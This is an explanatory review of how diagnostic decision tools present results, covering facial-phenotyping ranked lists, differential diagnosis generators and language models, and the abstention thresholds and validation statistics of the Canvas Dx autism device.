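A tool that covers hundreds of rare conditions seldom has data on enough patients with each one to calibrate a probability for it. Such tools usually rank the conditions and show the highest-ranked ones. The list can remind a doctor of a condition they had not considered, but it can also make a poor guess look like a leading diagnosis.

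About 30–40% of genetic disorders change the face in a recognisable way, according to *Multi-Level Evidence Aggregation for Robust Facial Phenotype Retrieval* (Hustinx, Kaffiné and colleagues, 2026). Most paediatricians will never have seen most of these disorders. Face2Gene, a web service from the company FDNA, compares a child's photograph with hundreds of syndromes. *The Approach to a Child with Dysmorphic Features*, a guide for paediatricians, describes its output as a ranked list of 30 syndromes, with a bar showing whether the similarity is low or high.

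### From a photograph to a ranked list

Face2Gene gives access to two programs. DeepGestalt has a fixed set of syndromes and calculates a score for each, so its makers need many photographs of a syndrome before they can add it. GestaltMatcher compares the child with individual patients who already have a diagnosis, so it can cover a syndrome with only one patient on file. It works in three steps:

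1. A neural network converts the photograph into a vector of 512 numbers that describes the face.
2. The program measures the distance between this vector *u* and the vector *v* of each stored photograph, using the cosine distance, d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). Two vectors that point the same way have a distance of 0, and the maximum is 2.
3. It sorts the stored photographs by distance and keeps the first appearance of each syndrome. If the five nearest photographs belong to patients with syndromes A, B, B, C and B, the list is A, B, C.

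Matching a child's face to the nearest stored photograph favours syndromes with many photographs, because a large collection is more likely to include someone who happens to resemble the child. Hustinx and colleagues reduced the problem by also measuring the distance to each syndrome's average face. Their combined distance gives the average a weight of 0.75 and the nearest photograph 0.25.

Suppose syndrome A has 200 stored photographs, the nearest at a distance of 0.50 and the average at 0.80. Syndrome B has four, the nearest at 0.55 and the average at 0.60. Ranking by the nearest photograph alone would put A first. Combining the nearest and average distances gives 0.73 for A and 0.59 for B, which puts B first.

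### Why some syndrome always ranks first

A ranked list of syndromes always has a top match, even when the child doesn't look much like any syndrome in the collection. The table gives invented distances between three children and a collection of three syndromes.

| Stored syndrome | Child with syndrome A | Child with a syndrome not on file | Unaffected child |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
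| B | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

All three children get the list A, B, C, although it is right for only one of them. If the screen showed similarity as 1 minus the distance, the unaffected child would have a "34%" match with syndrome A, which a parent could easily mistake for a one-in-three chance of having the syndrome. The first child's similarities of 65%, 38% and 26% add up to 129%, so they can't be the probabilities of competing diagnoses. They also don't reflect how rare each syndrome is, or how many children in the clinic have no syndrome.

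The same is largely true of real scores. In *Efficiency of Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping (DeepGestalt)*, Pantel, Hajjir and colleagues (2020) ran DeepGestalt on photographs of 323 people without a genetic syndrome, matched by age, sex and ethnicity to 323 patients. DeepGestalt has no category for an unaffected face. Its 30 suggestions included fragile X syndrome for 82% of the unaffected people, and 17 syndromes each appeared for more than half of them.

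*Validation of 3 Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping Tools (DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher, and D-Score)* (Reiter, Pantel and colleagues, 2024) reports a later test on the same unaffected group. Angelman syndrome appeared in the top 30 for 83% of them with DeepGestalt and 84% with GestaltMatcher. Angelman and fragile X both have mild facial features, which probably explains why so many ordinary faces resemble them. A doctor learns very little from seeing either syndrome on a list.

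Scores for affected patients can't be read as probabilities either. *AI-Based Facial Phenotyping Supports a Shared Molecular Axis* (2025) describes 14 people with Schuurs–Hoeijmakers syndrome, a rare genetic disorder. DeepGestalt placed the right diagnosis in the top ten for 13 of them, but the median score was only 0.30, close to the mean of 0.27 for the first suggestion in Pantel and colleagues' unaffected group.

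### Requiring a minimum similarity

The obvious remedy is to show a list only if the best match meets a threshold. In the invented table, a maximum distance of 0.60 would keep the list for the first child and return "no adequate match" for the other two.

FaceMatch, an Australian system, has a rule of this kind. In *Integration of EpiSign, facial phenotyping, and likelihood ratio interpretation of clinical abnormalities*, Forwood, Ashton and colleagues (2023) explain that a distance above 0.85 is uninformative, 0.80 to 0.85 indicates mild similarity, and below 0.80 is a possible match. They used FaceMatch on a one-year-old boy with delayed development and a DNA variant of uncertain significance in the gene *ARID1B*. His photograph alone produced no match. When the researchers limited the comparison to genes in which sequencing had found variants, *ARID1B* ranked first, with a distance of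 0.82.

That similarity is still mild, but it was useful because the DNA results had already reduced the candidates to a few genes. It would have meant little in a search of every syndrome. Other tests also pointed to *ARID1B*, and the laboratory reclassified the variant as likely to cause disease.

A cut-off on GestaltMatcher's top score that removed most unaffected people would also remove most patients. Reiter and colleagues found a median top score of 0.42 in unaffected people and between 0.39 and 0.43 in three groups of patients. The AUC for telling affected from unaffected people was 0.55, barely better than chance. DeepGestalt's top score separated the two groups better, with an AUC of 0.73, but they still overlapped heavily.

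A second program can make the decision instead. Pantel and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the whole list of 30 scores, which raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.89. It flagged 76% of the patients and cleared 86% of the unaffected people. At those rates, if 5% of the children at a clinic had a syndrome, fewer than a quarter of those flagged would be affected. FDNA's D-Score, a single number for how unusual a face is, had an AUC of 0.86 in Reiter and colleagues' test.

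Both programs are weakest for syndromes that change the face only slightly. Pantel and colleagues' classifier recognised seven of 19 people with Klinefelter syndrome. Even a distinctive condition can be missed. *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to the Craniofacial Recapitulation of Crisponi/Cold-Induced Sweating Syndrome* (2025) reports D-Scores above a threshold of 0.75 for 55 of 57 patients, but one of the other two scored 0.1.

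A "no adequate match" result must be worded so that it isn't mistaken for "no genetic syndrome". *AI-Guided Systems Neurogenomics in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026), a review, points out that some developmental disorders have no consistent facial appearance. A suitable message might be: "This photograph does not closely resemble any of the 710 disorders on file. The child may have no syndrome, a syndrome that is not on file, or one that does not affect the face. This result is not a reason to cancel genetic testing."

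### How often the right syndrome is on the list

Researchers usually report top-1 accuracy, the share of patients whose true diagnosis ranks first, and top-10 accuracy, the share for whom it is among the first ten. In the original DeepGestalt paper, Gurovich, Hanani and colleagues (2018) reported a top-10 accuracy of 91% over more than 215 syndromes. Later tests on wider collections of photographs have given lower figures.

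| Program and test | Syndromes | Top-1 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGestalt, Reiter and colleagues | 110 | 56% | 79% |
| GestaltMatcher, Reiter and colleagues | 103 | 43% | 67% |
| GestaltMatcher with average faces, more than six patients on file, Hustinx and colleagues | 349 | 47% | 75% |
| GestaltMatcher with average faces, six or fewer patients on file, Hustinx and colleagues | 361 | 23% | 44% |

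The choice of syndromes strongly affects these results. When Reiter and colleagues ran DeepGestalt only on the 17 syndromes from the 2020 study, its top-10 accuracy was again 91%.

The most recent figures, published in August 2026, are from Hustinx and colleagues. Without the average faces, top-1 accuracy was 39% for the better-represented syndromes and 19% for the others. Several photographs of the same child also help. Among patients with more than one photograph and a well-represented syndrome, the full method raised top-1 accuracy from 46% to 61%. Most of the benefit of extra photographs came from the second one.

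Every patient in that test had a disorder that was in the database. The 75% therefore doesn't apply to a paediatrician's patients, many of whom have no syndrome or one that the database lacks. Adding a few photographs can greatly improve recognition of a poorly covered condition. *DDX3X Syndrome* (2026) reports that adding 21 photographs to Face2Gene's training data raised recognition of that syndrome by 30 percentage points. Face2Gene then listed the syndrome among its leading suggestions for all eight female patients, but still not for the only male patient.

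### Results by ancestry and age

Comparisons of accuracy between ancestry groups can mislead if the groups have different syndromes. In *GestaltMatcher Database*, Lesmann, Hustinx and colleagues (2024) tested GestaltMatcher on 882 photographs. Top-1 accuracy was 62% for patients of African ancestry and 55% for those of European ancestry. But the European group was much larger and included more of the very rare disorders on which the program is least accurate. When the researchers compared only disorders present in both groups, accuracy was higher for the European group.

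| Comparison | Shared disorders | Photographs | Top-1 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African ancestry | 6 | 14 | 64% | 86% |
| European ancestry | 6 | 32 | 81% | 97% |
| Asian ancestry | 36 | 83 | 58% | 84% |
| European ancestry | 36 | 139 | 65% | 88% |

With only 14 photographs, the 95% confidence interval for the African group's top-1 accuracy runs from roughly 39% to 84%, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. A separate experiment gives better evidence that the training data matter. Lesmann and colleagues trained the program twice on about 4,700 photographs, once with only European patients and once with a third of the photographs from other groups. Including the other groups raised top-1 accuracy from 29% to 54% for patients of sub-Saharan ancestry and lowered it from 56% to 52% for Europeans.

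GestaltMatcher's top-1 accuracy was lowest for babies under one, at 53%, compared with 57% at ages five to nine and 58% at ten and over. Only 53 of the photographs showed babies, so a gap of this size could easily be chance. Almost half of the photographs had no recorded age. GestaltMatcher may be slightly worse for babies, but the present evidence is too limited to show by how much.

### Giving the photograph to a general model

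A doctor or parent might upload the photograph to a general AI model instead. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Rare Genetic Diseases From Facial Images Using Visual Prompting*, tested three models that a hospital can run on its own computers, asking each for 50 possible diagnoses per photograph. The main test had 882 photographs of 275 disorders, the same numbers as in Lesmann and colleagues' test. The general models included the right disorder among their 50 guesses for only 14% to 18% of the photographs, whereas GestaltMatcher had ranked it first for 57%.

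A fixed list of 50 disorders, drawn at random from the database, included the correct diagnosis for 12% of the same photographs. For disorders with few photographs on file, it did so for 8%, while no general model exceeded 1.4%. The comparison favours the random list, because the list contained only disorders from the database, whereas the models could name any disease. Still, other results suggest that the models hardly used the child's face. In one version of the main test, each model's five most frequent first choices made up 72% to 93% of all its first choices, although the five most common true diagnoses accounted for only 17% of the photographs. When the researchers substituted another patient's photograph, accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

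The models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether the list contained the right answer. All three marked the evidence as insufficient for most photographs, but this did not reliably separate good lists from bad ones. Song and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning, and larger commercial models may do better. Until someone shows that they do, a general model is a poor substitute for a facial-analysis tool.

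### Differential generators

A differential generator uses symptoms, signs and test results to produce a list of possible diagnoses. One of the best known is Isabel, which began as a tool for paediatrics. *DDx Generator*, a page by its maker, Isabel Healthcare, lists a first evaluation in the acute children's units of four hospitals. The company says that Isabel's list generally includes the correct diagnosis in 95% of cases.

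Earlier independent results were lower and varied widely. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a 2016 meta-analysis, found a pooled rate of 89% for Isabel and 68% for DXplain, an older generator. *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases* (2022) found that Isabel's rate was 74% on cases from a doctors' website, 68% on published cases from a medical journal and 30% on cases from Afghanistan. A generator that does well on textbook-like cases from rich countries can do badly elsewhere.

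More recent work on Isabel does not establish how well it now performs in children. *Cracking the code* (2025) compared it with expert case conferences on rare disease and found that it helped when clinicians first filtered the information they entered, but the patients were aged 18 to 64.

Language models can use a doctor's notes as written. *Diagnostic efficacy of large language models in the pediatric emergency department* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which 64% of ChatGPT-4's lists of possible diagnoses included the correct one. In another study, of common conditions, 93% of an earlier version's lists included it, but physicians ranked the diagnoses better.

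Results depend heavily on the type of case and what the model is compared with. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (2026) tested seven language models on 5,213 published reports of genetic disease. The best model ranked the right diagnosis first in 23.6% of cases. Exomiser, a conventional program that matches a patient's features to known diseases, did so in 35.5% without using DNA data. The study appeared in February 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since.

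*Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* (2025) is a smaller study of very hard cases. It covers 90 patients, half of whom had their first symptoms before they were eight months old. Two language models reached the diagnosis in 13.3% and 10.0% of cases, compared with 5.6% for clinical review, but only the first model's advantage was statistically significant. That model gave a helpful list of possible diagnoses for fewer than a quarter of the patients. At an estimated three cents a case, it may still be worth trying when specialists have run out of ideas.

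At a first consultation, the doctor has few results to enter. Labmate Online's *LLMs fall short in differential diagnosis if in initial low-data clinical consultations* (2026) reports a Mass General Brigham evaluation of 21 models, which could reach correct diagnoses from full data but struggled at this early stage. Most improved when they had laboratory results and imaging, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. This is a problem for family doctors, who need the list most before they order any tests.

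Some tests on children's cases also make the task easier than it would be in a clinic. *Accuracy of large language models in generating differential diagnosis from clinical presentation* (Jung, Phillipi and colleagues, 2025) used 164 cases from a paediatric radiology textbook and gave the models written descriptions of the scans, so a person had already found the abnormality and put it into words. The textbook might also have been in the models' training data. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) avoided that risk by comparing DXplain, ChatGPT and Gemini on 36 unpublished cases.

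### How long the list should be

A longer list is more likely to contain the right diagnosis, but each added entry is less likely to be correct than those above it. In Reiter and colleagues' test, extending DeepGestalt's list from 10 syndromes to 30 raised the share of patients whose list included the right one from 79% to 88%. For 100 such patients, doctors would have to consider 2,000 more suggestions to find nine more diagnoses.

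A long list may be worthwhile for a geneticist who can compare it with a DNA result in minutes. Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 German geneticists for *Workflow analysis and evaluation of a next-generation phenotyping tool*, and one said they would never make a diagnosis from Face2Gene without molecular evidence. A family doctor who might order a test for each entry needs a much shorter list. Isabel can list up to 100 diagnoses, which is too many to work through in a short appointment.

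The list can vary in length. A conformal set, for example, usually contains more diagnoses when the case is unclear. A simpler design would show five diagnoses and a button to show the rest, labelled with how often the right diagnosis falls outside the first five.

Evidence that lists change decisions comes mainly from a 2006 experiment with Isabel. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* describes 76 participants, from students to consultants, who made a plan for each case, consulted Isabel and then revised it. In 94 of 751 case episodes (12.5%), they added at least one important diagnosis they had missed. They did not delete any important diagnosis.

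The effect on participants' choice of tests was more mixed. They added important tests in 70 episodes but removed important ones in 44. Some of these changes may have come simply from thinking about the case a second time. The experiment also didn't vary the length or order of the list, so it can't show whether a wrong diagnosis does more damage when listed first than when listed tenth. Makers could test this cheaply by giving different doctors the same entries in different orders.

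### Ranking by likelihood or by danger

Most lists rank conditions by likelihood or similarity, which suits a doctor who wants the best explanation of the findings. But a rare, dangerous condition can appear far down such a list. A tool could instead multiply each condition's probability by the harm of missing it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 feverish children have a minor viral infection and two have meningitis, and the designer counts missing meningitis as 1,000 times worse than missing the viral infection. The viral infection scores 0.9 and meningitis scores 2, so meningitis is listed first.

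But it would then be listed first for almost every feverish child, and doctors would soon stop noticing it. The factor of 1,000 is also a guess. Another designer might choose 100, which would reverse the order. Isabel keeps a single ranking and adds red markers to dangerous diseases. This is better than no warning, but doctors who stop reading before the sixtieth entry won't see a marker there.

The better design ranks diagnoses by likelihood and has a short, separate section for conditions that the doctor must not miss. A condition should stay in that section for as long as it fits the findings and nobody has recorded the observations that would make it very unlikely. This would keep dangerous alternatives in view even where the FDA accepts a single answer.

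### Evidence for and against each entry

A bare name gives the doctor no way to judge why a diagnosis is on the list. One method of showing the reasons uses likelihood ratios. The ratio for a finding is how often it occurs in children with the condition, divided by how often it occurs in those without it. The program multiplies these ratios together:

odds after the findings = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

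A ratio above 1 counts for the diagnosis and one below 1 counts against it, so the screen can show which findings moved an entry up or down. The formula assumes the findings are independent within each group. If vomiting and poor feeding usually occur together, the program counts much of the same evidence twice. LIRICAL, one of the programs in the *ARID1B* case, uses this approach for genetic disease. It gave *ARID1B* a probability of 96%.

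Facial tools can show measurable evidence too. *FaceKit* (2026) describes software that locates 478 points on a face, calculates 120 measurements and can compare them with a reference group. A geneticist could see that a child's eyes are unusually far apart, as in Crouzon syndrome, and check this with a ruler. The measurements depend on the quality of the photograph, since a turned head can make a symmetrical face look uneven.

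Language models can write a reason for every diagnosis on the list, but a fluent reason may have little connection with the case. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (2026) proposes a measure of how strongly the case description supports each diagnosis. A simpler safeguard is to link each reason to the line in the child's record it came from, and to mark unrecorded findings as "unknown". Otherwise, if the record does not mention a rash, a doctor may assume there was none.

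### A feverish baby, presented in two ways

Suppose a ten-month-old girl has had a temperature of 39.5°C for two days and has vomited once. She has no cough or runny nose, her ears look normal, and she is alert. All the figures in this example are invented. A misleading tool might show this list:

| Rank | Condition | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Viral infection | 91% |
| 2 | Roseola | 84% |
| 3 | Middle-ear infection | 78% |
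| 4 | Hand, foot and mouth disease | 71% |
| 12 | Urinary tract infection | 38% |
| 27 | Bacterial meningitis | 15% |

The "match" measures only similarity, although it looks like a probability. Roseola and hand, foot and mouth disease are themselves viral infections, so viral infections take up three of the first four places. The ear infection ranks third even though the doctor has looked at her ears. A urinary tract infection, which can cause fever with no other obvious source in a baby, is listed well below where a busy doctor will stop reading.

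A better tool would group the viral infections and show what it has and hasn't used:

| Condition | For | Against | Not yet known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most likely** | | | |
| Viral infection | Commonest cause of fever at this age | No cough or runny nose | Contact with other sick children |
| Urinary tract infection | No other source found, vomiting | Less common than a virus | Urine result |
| **Do not miss** | | | |
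| Bacterial meningitis | Fever, vomiting | Alert | Whether the soft spot on her skull bulges |
| Sepsis | Fever | Alert | Heart rate, breathing rate, skin colour |

Below the table, the tool would recommend a urine test as the best way to distinguish between the first two entries. A test for viruses would be less useful, because a baby can have a virus and a urinary infection at the same time.

The tool could also show what the test would change. Suppose 7% of similar babies have a urinary infection, and a rapid urine test has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. A positive result would raise the probability to 39%, enough to justify a laboratory culture and perhaps treatment while the doctor waits for the result. A negative result would lower it to about 1%. Either way, meningitis and sepsis would stay on the screen until someone had examined her soft spot and recorded her heart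 rate, breathing and colour.

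## Withholding a result when the evidence is unclear

A tool that ranks possible diagnoses always puts one first, and a tool that sorts children into "disease" and "no disease" always chooses one, even when the evidence is unclear. Abstention lets a tool withhold a result for children about whom it would too often be wrong. The remaining results are more reliable, but some sick children get no answer, and published accuracy figures often leave those children out.

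### How two thresholds work

The simplest method compares a child's score with two cut-offs. Ko, Kline and colleagues (2025), in *Abstention and Threshold Identification for Uncertainty Management in Clinical Decision Tools*, state the rule for a model that gives each child a probability *p* of autism:

- If *p* is below the lower threshold *t_L*, the result is negative.
- If *p* is above the upper threshold *t_U*, the result is positive.
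- Otherwise, the model gives no result.

Canvas Dx applies the same rule to a score from 1 to 6, according to the FDA's 2021 decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces. Cognoa originally called an abstention "no result" and now calls it "indeterminate".

Two numbers describe how such a tool performs. With TP and FP for true and false positives, TN and FN for true and false negatives, and *N* for all the children tested, they are

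determinate rate = (TP + FP + TN + FN) / N

error among determinate results = (FP + FN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)

Moving the thresholds further apart lowers the determinate rate and usually lowers the error rate too. Neither rate means much alone, because a tool that gave a result for only one child in 1,000 could easily have no errors.

If the probabilities are well calibrated, a designer can derive the thresholds from the harm that each outcome does. Let *M* be the cost of missing a child with the condition, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *A* the cost of an abstention. A negative result has an expected cost of *pM*, and a positive result has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Abstention is the cheapest choice when *A* is smaller than both, which means

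A/M < p < 1 − A/F

If a designer sets *M* at 10, *F* at 4 and *A* at 1, the tool should abstain when the probability of the condition is between 10% and 75%. If the wait for a specialist grows so long that an abstention does twice the harm, *A* becomes 2 and the range narrows to 20–50%. The right thresholds therefore depend on local waiting times, which the maker of a nationally marketed product can't know for every clinic.

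Ko and colleagues measured the trade-off between accuracy and abstention with an autism model that uses six features of a child's behaviour. Clinicians and lay people rated videos of 1,031 children from homes, clinics, a phone game and YouTube. The researchers wanted messy data to make the test hard. For each limit on how often the model could abstain, they searched for the pair of thresholds that gave the highest combined sensitivity and specificity among the children who got a result.

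| Most abstention allowed | Lower and upper thresholds | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 (single) | 66.5% | 71.3% |
| 10% | 0.40 and 0.55 | 71.4% | 72.3% |
| 30% | 0.30 and 0.75 | 74.5% | 78.8% |
| 50% | 0.16 and 0.85 | 86.4% | 74.9% |

The improvement is modest given how many children get no result. According to the paper's text, the model can reach 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity by abstaining on about 20–30% of children, but the researchers' own search found no thresholds that achieved this even when the model could abstain on 40%. The abstention rate needed is probably higher still, because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same children.

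The designer can also set the thresholds so that withholding results mainly reduces one kind of error. When the model could withhold up to half of its results, one pair of thresholds gave a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 71%, while another gave a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 90%. The first pair would suit a clinic that mainly wants to avoid missing autism, and the second would suit one that uses positive results to allocate scarce treatment places.

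### The Canvas Dx validation study

Megerian, Dey and colleagues (2022) report the main evidence on Canvas Dx in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism*. They ran the study at 14 sites in six US states to support Cognoa's application to the FDA, and some of them worked for the company. A specialist at the site assessed each child, and another reviewed the child's history and a video of the assessment. If they disagreed, a third specialist decided.

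Cognoa had set the thresholds on earlier data. It had agreed with the FDA that the positive predictive value must exceed 65% and the negative predictive value 85%. The study also had to report how often the software gave no result, but this had no target, so a version that gave a result for only one child in 20 could have met the same requirements.

| Software's result | Autistic | Not autistic | Total |
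|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| No result | 58 | 232 | 290 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| Total | 122 | 303 | 425 |

Of the 425 children, 135 (32%) received a determinate result, and 16 of those results (12%) were wrong. Sensitivity and specificity depend on whether the calculation includes the 290 children without a result.

| Measure | Among determinate results (95% interval) | Among all children (95% interval) |
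|---|---|---|
| Autistic children with a positive result | 63 of 64, 98% (92–100%) | 63 of 122, 52% (42–61%) |
| Non-autistic children with a negative result | 56 of 71, 79% (68–88%) | 56 of 303, 18% (14–23%) |

Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. A parent who asks how often the software recognises an autistic child needs the 52% figure. The 98% covers only the autistic children who received a positive or negative result, and nearly half of all the autistic children received neither.

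The 95% interval for the determinate rate is 27% to 36%, calculated from the 2021 summary's interval of 63.58% to 72.64% for the rate of no result. The clearance summary from FDA (2025) misprints the interval for the determinate rate as 63.58% to 87.67%, which doesn't contain the reported rate of 31.76%. This looks like a copying error, because the lower limit belongs to the no-result rate and the upper limit to specificity.

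### Errors in reading these figures

Researchers disagree about how to count abstentions. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a table with a separate row for them, like the one above, because excluding unclear cases can leave an unrepresentative group of easy ones. It also recommends a conservative calculation, "intention to diagnose", which counts an abstention as a missed case if the patient has the condition and as a false alarm if not. This calculation produces the 52% and 18%.

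Megerian and colleagues give the same two figures but misinterpret them, writing that sensitivity and specificity would fall to 52% and 18% if the software could not abstain. That would happen only if it got all 290 unclear cases wrong. Tossing a coin for each of those cases would have given a sensitivity of about 75% and a specificity of about 57%. The low figures accurately describe how many children the software identified or cleared, but they greatly understate how well it would do if it had to answer every time.

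When FDA announced the authorisation, it mixed the two ways of counting. It gave the device's accuracy as 98.4% in patients with autism and 78.9% in those without, which leaves out the abstentions. It then reported false positives in 15 of 303 children without autism, which includes them. The announcement therefore implies two false-positive rates for children without autism, 21% among those who get a result and 5% among all who take the test.

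Abstention also breaks the usual formula for the positive predictive value. A doctor who enters a sensitivity of 98%, a specificity of 79% and an autism rate of 29% gets 65%, although the study's actual figure was 81%. The software gave a result to 52% of the autistic children but only 23% of the others, so autistic children made up 47% of those with a result. The correct calculation uses the share of all autistic children who tested positive (51.6%) and the share of all non-autistic children who did (4.95%). If π is the share of tested children who are autistic, then

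PPV = 0.516π / [0.516π + 0.0495(1 − π)]

In a clinic where 10% of the tested children are autistic, the positive predictive value is 54%. It drops below the agreed minimum of 65% when fewer than about 15% of the tested children are autistic. Canvas Dx is for children whose development already worries someone, which keeps the proportion who are autistic fairly high.

### What "no result" means for a child

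Of the 290 children without a result, 58 (20%) were autistic, compared with 29% of the whole study. An abstention thus lowered the probability of autism somewhat: 48% of autistic children got no result, compared with 77% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.62. But 20% is still about six times the rate of 1 in 31 among American eight-year-olds, so a doctor would be wrong to tell the family that the test found nothing.

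Most of the other children without a result also needed help. Specialists diagnosed a different developmental or behavioural condition in 206 of the 290 and found no condition in only 26. The software gave no result for 79 of the 106 children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, all eight with a mood disorder and all seven with separation anxiety.

Megerian and colleagues point out that 91% of the children without a result had at least one diagnosed condition, autism included. This doesn't show that the software abstains on complicated children, because the figure was also 91% for the whole study and 90% for the children who did get a result. Even among the 40 children with no diagnosis, only 14 got a negative result.

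The specialists' certainty doesn't clearly explain the abstentions either. They were completely certain of the diagnosis for 71% of the autistic children with a positive result and 64% of those without a result, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some children whom the software can't classify may therefore be straightforward for a specialist to diagnose.

Newer versions grade an indeterminate result as low, moderate or high. Resnik and colleagues report that, in the group Cognoa used to develop the grades, 5% of children graded low were autistic, compared with 25% of those graded moderate and 35% of those graded high. A doctor who took "high" to mean "probably autistic" would therefore usually be wrong.

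The same grades meant something different in an analysis of the first 254 Canvas Dx prescriptions after authorisation. There, the shares were 12.5%, 33% and 56%. Autism was about twice as common in this group (55%, compared with 27% in the development group), which would raise all three. The analysts also drew the boundaries between the grades from these same children, so the differences may be smaller in others. A report should give the number and the comparison group along with the grade. An invented example:

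> The software did not give a result, which does not rule autism in or out. In the maker's study, 58 of 290 children without a result were autistic, and most of the others had another developmental condition. Your child still needs an assessment.

The reason for an abstention also matters. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of statistical methods, describes a proposal to report valid inconclusive results separately from invalid ones. A clear video of a child with a mixture of signs can give a valid result between the two thresholds, while a video too dark to score gives an invalid one. If both appear as "indeterminate", a family whose video was too dark may wait months for a specialist when they only needed to film another in better light.

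A clinic should also count the families who don't finish. In the validation study, the families of 585 of the 711 enrolled children completed all the questionnaires and videos. If the study's determinate rate held for all 585, about 26 of every 100 enrolled children got a positive or negative result.

### Results in later use

The software has given a result more often since the validation study. The later groups include the 254 prescriptions, the 28 children at Resnik and colleagues' clinic in Washington, and 80 children in *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*. In that study, seven family and community doctors used Canvas Dx within ECHO Autism, a programme that trains primary care clinicians to diagnose autism.

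| Group | Autistic | Determinate rate | Autistic children identified | Non-autistic children cleared | Autistic among those without a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation study (425) | 29% | 32% | 63 of 122 (52%) | 56 of 303 (18%) | 58 of 290 (20%) |
| First prescriptions (254) | 55% | 63% | 110 of 139 (79%) | 40 of 115 (35%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| ECHO Autism (80) | 60% | 52.5% | 40 of 48 (83%) | 2 of 32 (6%) | 8 of 38 (21%) |
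| Washington clinic (28) | 68% | 79% | 16 of 19 (84%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

For the children in the ECHO study, the software was good at confirming autism but almost useless for ruling it out. All 42 of its positive and negative results agreed with the clinician's diagnosis, which gives 100% on all four accuracy measures. But only two of those results were negative, so the 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 16% to 100%.

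The studies also used weaker standards for the correct diagnosis than the validation study did. Like the Washington specialists, the ECHO doctors saw the software's result before making their diagnoses. For the 254 prescriptions, a panel of specialists did not see the result, but they judged the same questionnaires and videos that the software had used. A home video that failed to show a child's difficulties could have led both the panel and the software to a wrong result.

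Cognoa had a stake in most of this work. It sponsored the ECHO study, paid for the devices and employed several of the authors, although an independent third party carried out the first analysis. The 254-prescription analysis had four authors, of whom two were Cognoa employees and another was a co-founder who held stock. The Washington authors list only a university and a hospital as affiliations.

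The determinate rate rose partly because a higher share of the children were autistic, and the software gives a result more often for autistic children. But this can't explain most of the rise. If the software had given results for autistic and non-autistic children at the same rates as in the validation study, the determinate rate would have been about 39% for the 254 prescriptions, rather than 63%, and 43% for the Washington clinic, rather than 79%.

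Resnik and colleagues suggest that differences in patients, referral and workflow explain why the determinate rates differ, but changed thresholds are another possible reason. The ECHO paper reports that after the study ended, in November 2023, Cognoa updated the thresholds to reduce the number of indeterminate results. The Washington clinic used the software in 2025, so it may have used the updated thresholds. A published determinate rate is therefore hard to interpret without the software version and its thresholds.

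By contrast, the prevalence of autism is enough to explain why the positive predictive value was higher among the 254 prescriptions (92%) than in the validation study (81%). Using only the validation study's results and a prevalence of 55%, the formula above gives 93%, without assuming that the software had become better at recognising autism.

### Moving the thresholds without a new submission

In April 2025, the FDA cleared a predetermined change control plan for Canvas Dx. This is an agreement on future changes that a maker may introduce without another application, provided it stays within the plan. According to FDA, Cognoa may make three kinds of change:

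- It may move the thresholds, leaving the algorithm as it is.
- It may retrain the algorithm on new data with the same inputs.
- It may add questions about behaviour that a parent, video analyst or clinician can answer through the existing questionnaires.

The software must still be for the same group of children and the same purpose. Cognoa must evaluate each change and verify the software, but it submitted no new clinical tests with the plan. A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission.

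The plan makes sense for a tool that gave no result to 68% of the children in its main study. If new data show that the software can safely give a result to more of them, a long review would delay a real benefit. The danger is that a company has a commercial reason to raise the share of children who get a result, because doctors have little use for a product that often gives none.

The analysis of the 254 prescriptions shows what is at stake, because it recalculated the results with different thresholds.

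| Setting | Children with a result | True positives | False positives | True negatives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 55 | 40 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Actual | 160 | 110 | 9 | 40 | 1 |
| Loose | 205 | 120 | 22 | 59 | 4 |

The loose setting gives results to 45 more children, but only 29 of those results would be correct, and 13 of the 23 positive ones would be wrong. Overall accuracy among determinate results would fall only from 94% to 87%, because the average also includes easier cases. Anyone reviewing a change of thresholds should therefore ask for separate results for the children who would newly get an answer.

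The analysts describe most of the loose setting's accuracy measures as statistically equivalent to those of the actual setting, meaning that the differences were not statistically significant. That is weak reassurance in a group this small, because the number of missed autistic children rose from one to four. A proper test of equivalence would set the largest acceptable loss of accuracy in advance and enrol enough children to rule out a larger one.

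The settings also need to be compared at the same prevalence of autism. Under the loose setting, the positive predictive value was 85% in the 254 children, above both the 65% minimum and the 81% from the validation study, but more than half of those children were autistic. If only 29% had been autistic, as in the validation study, the loose setting would have given about 64%, just below the minimum, and the actual setting about 80%. A company that tested a new threshold mainly in specialist clinics could therefore meet its target with a setting that would miss it in ordinary practices.

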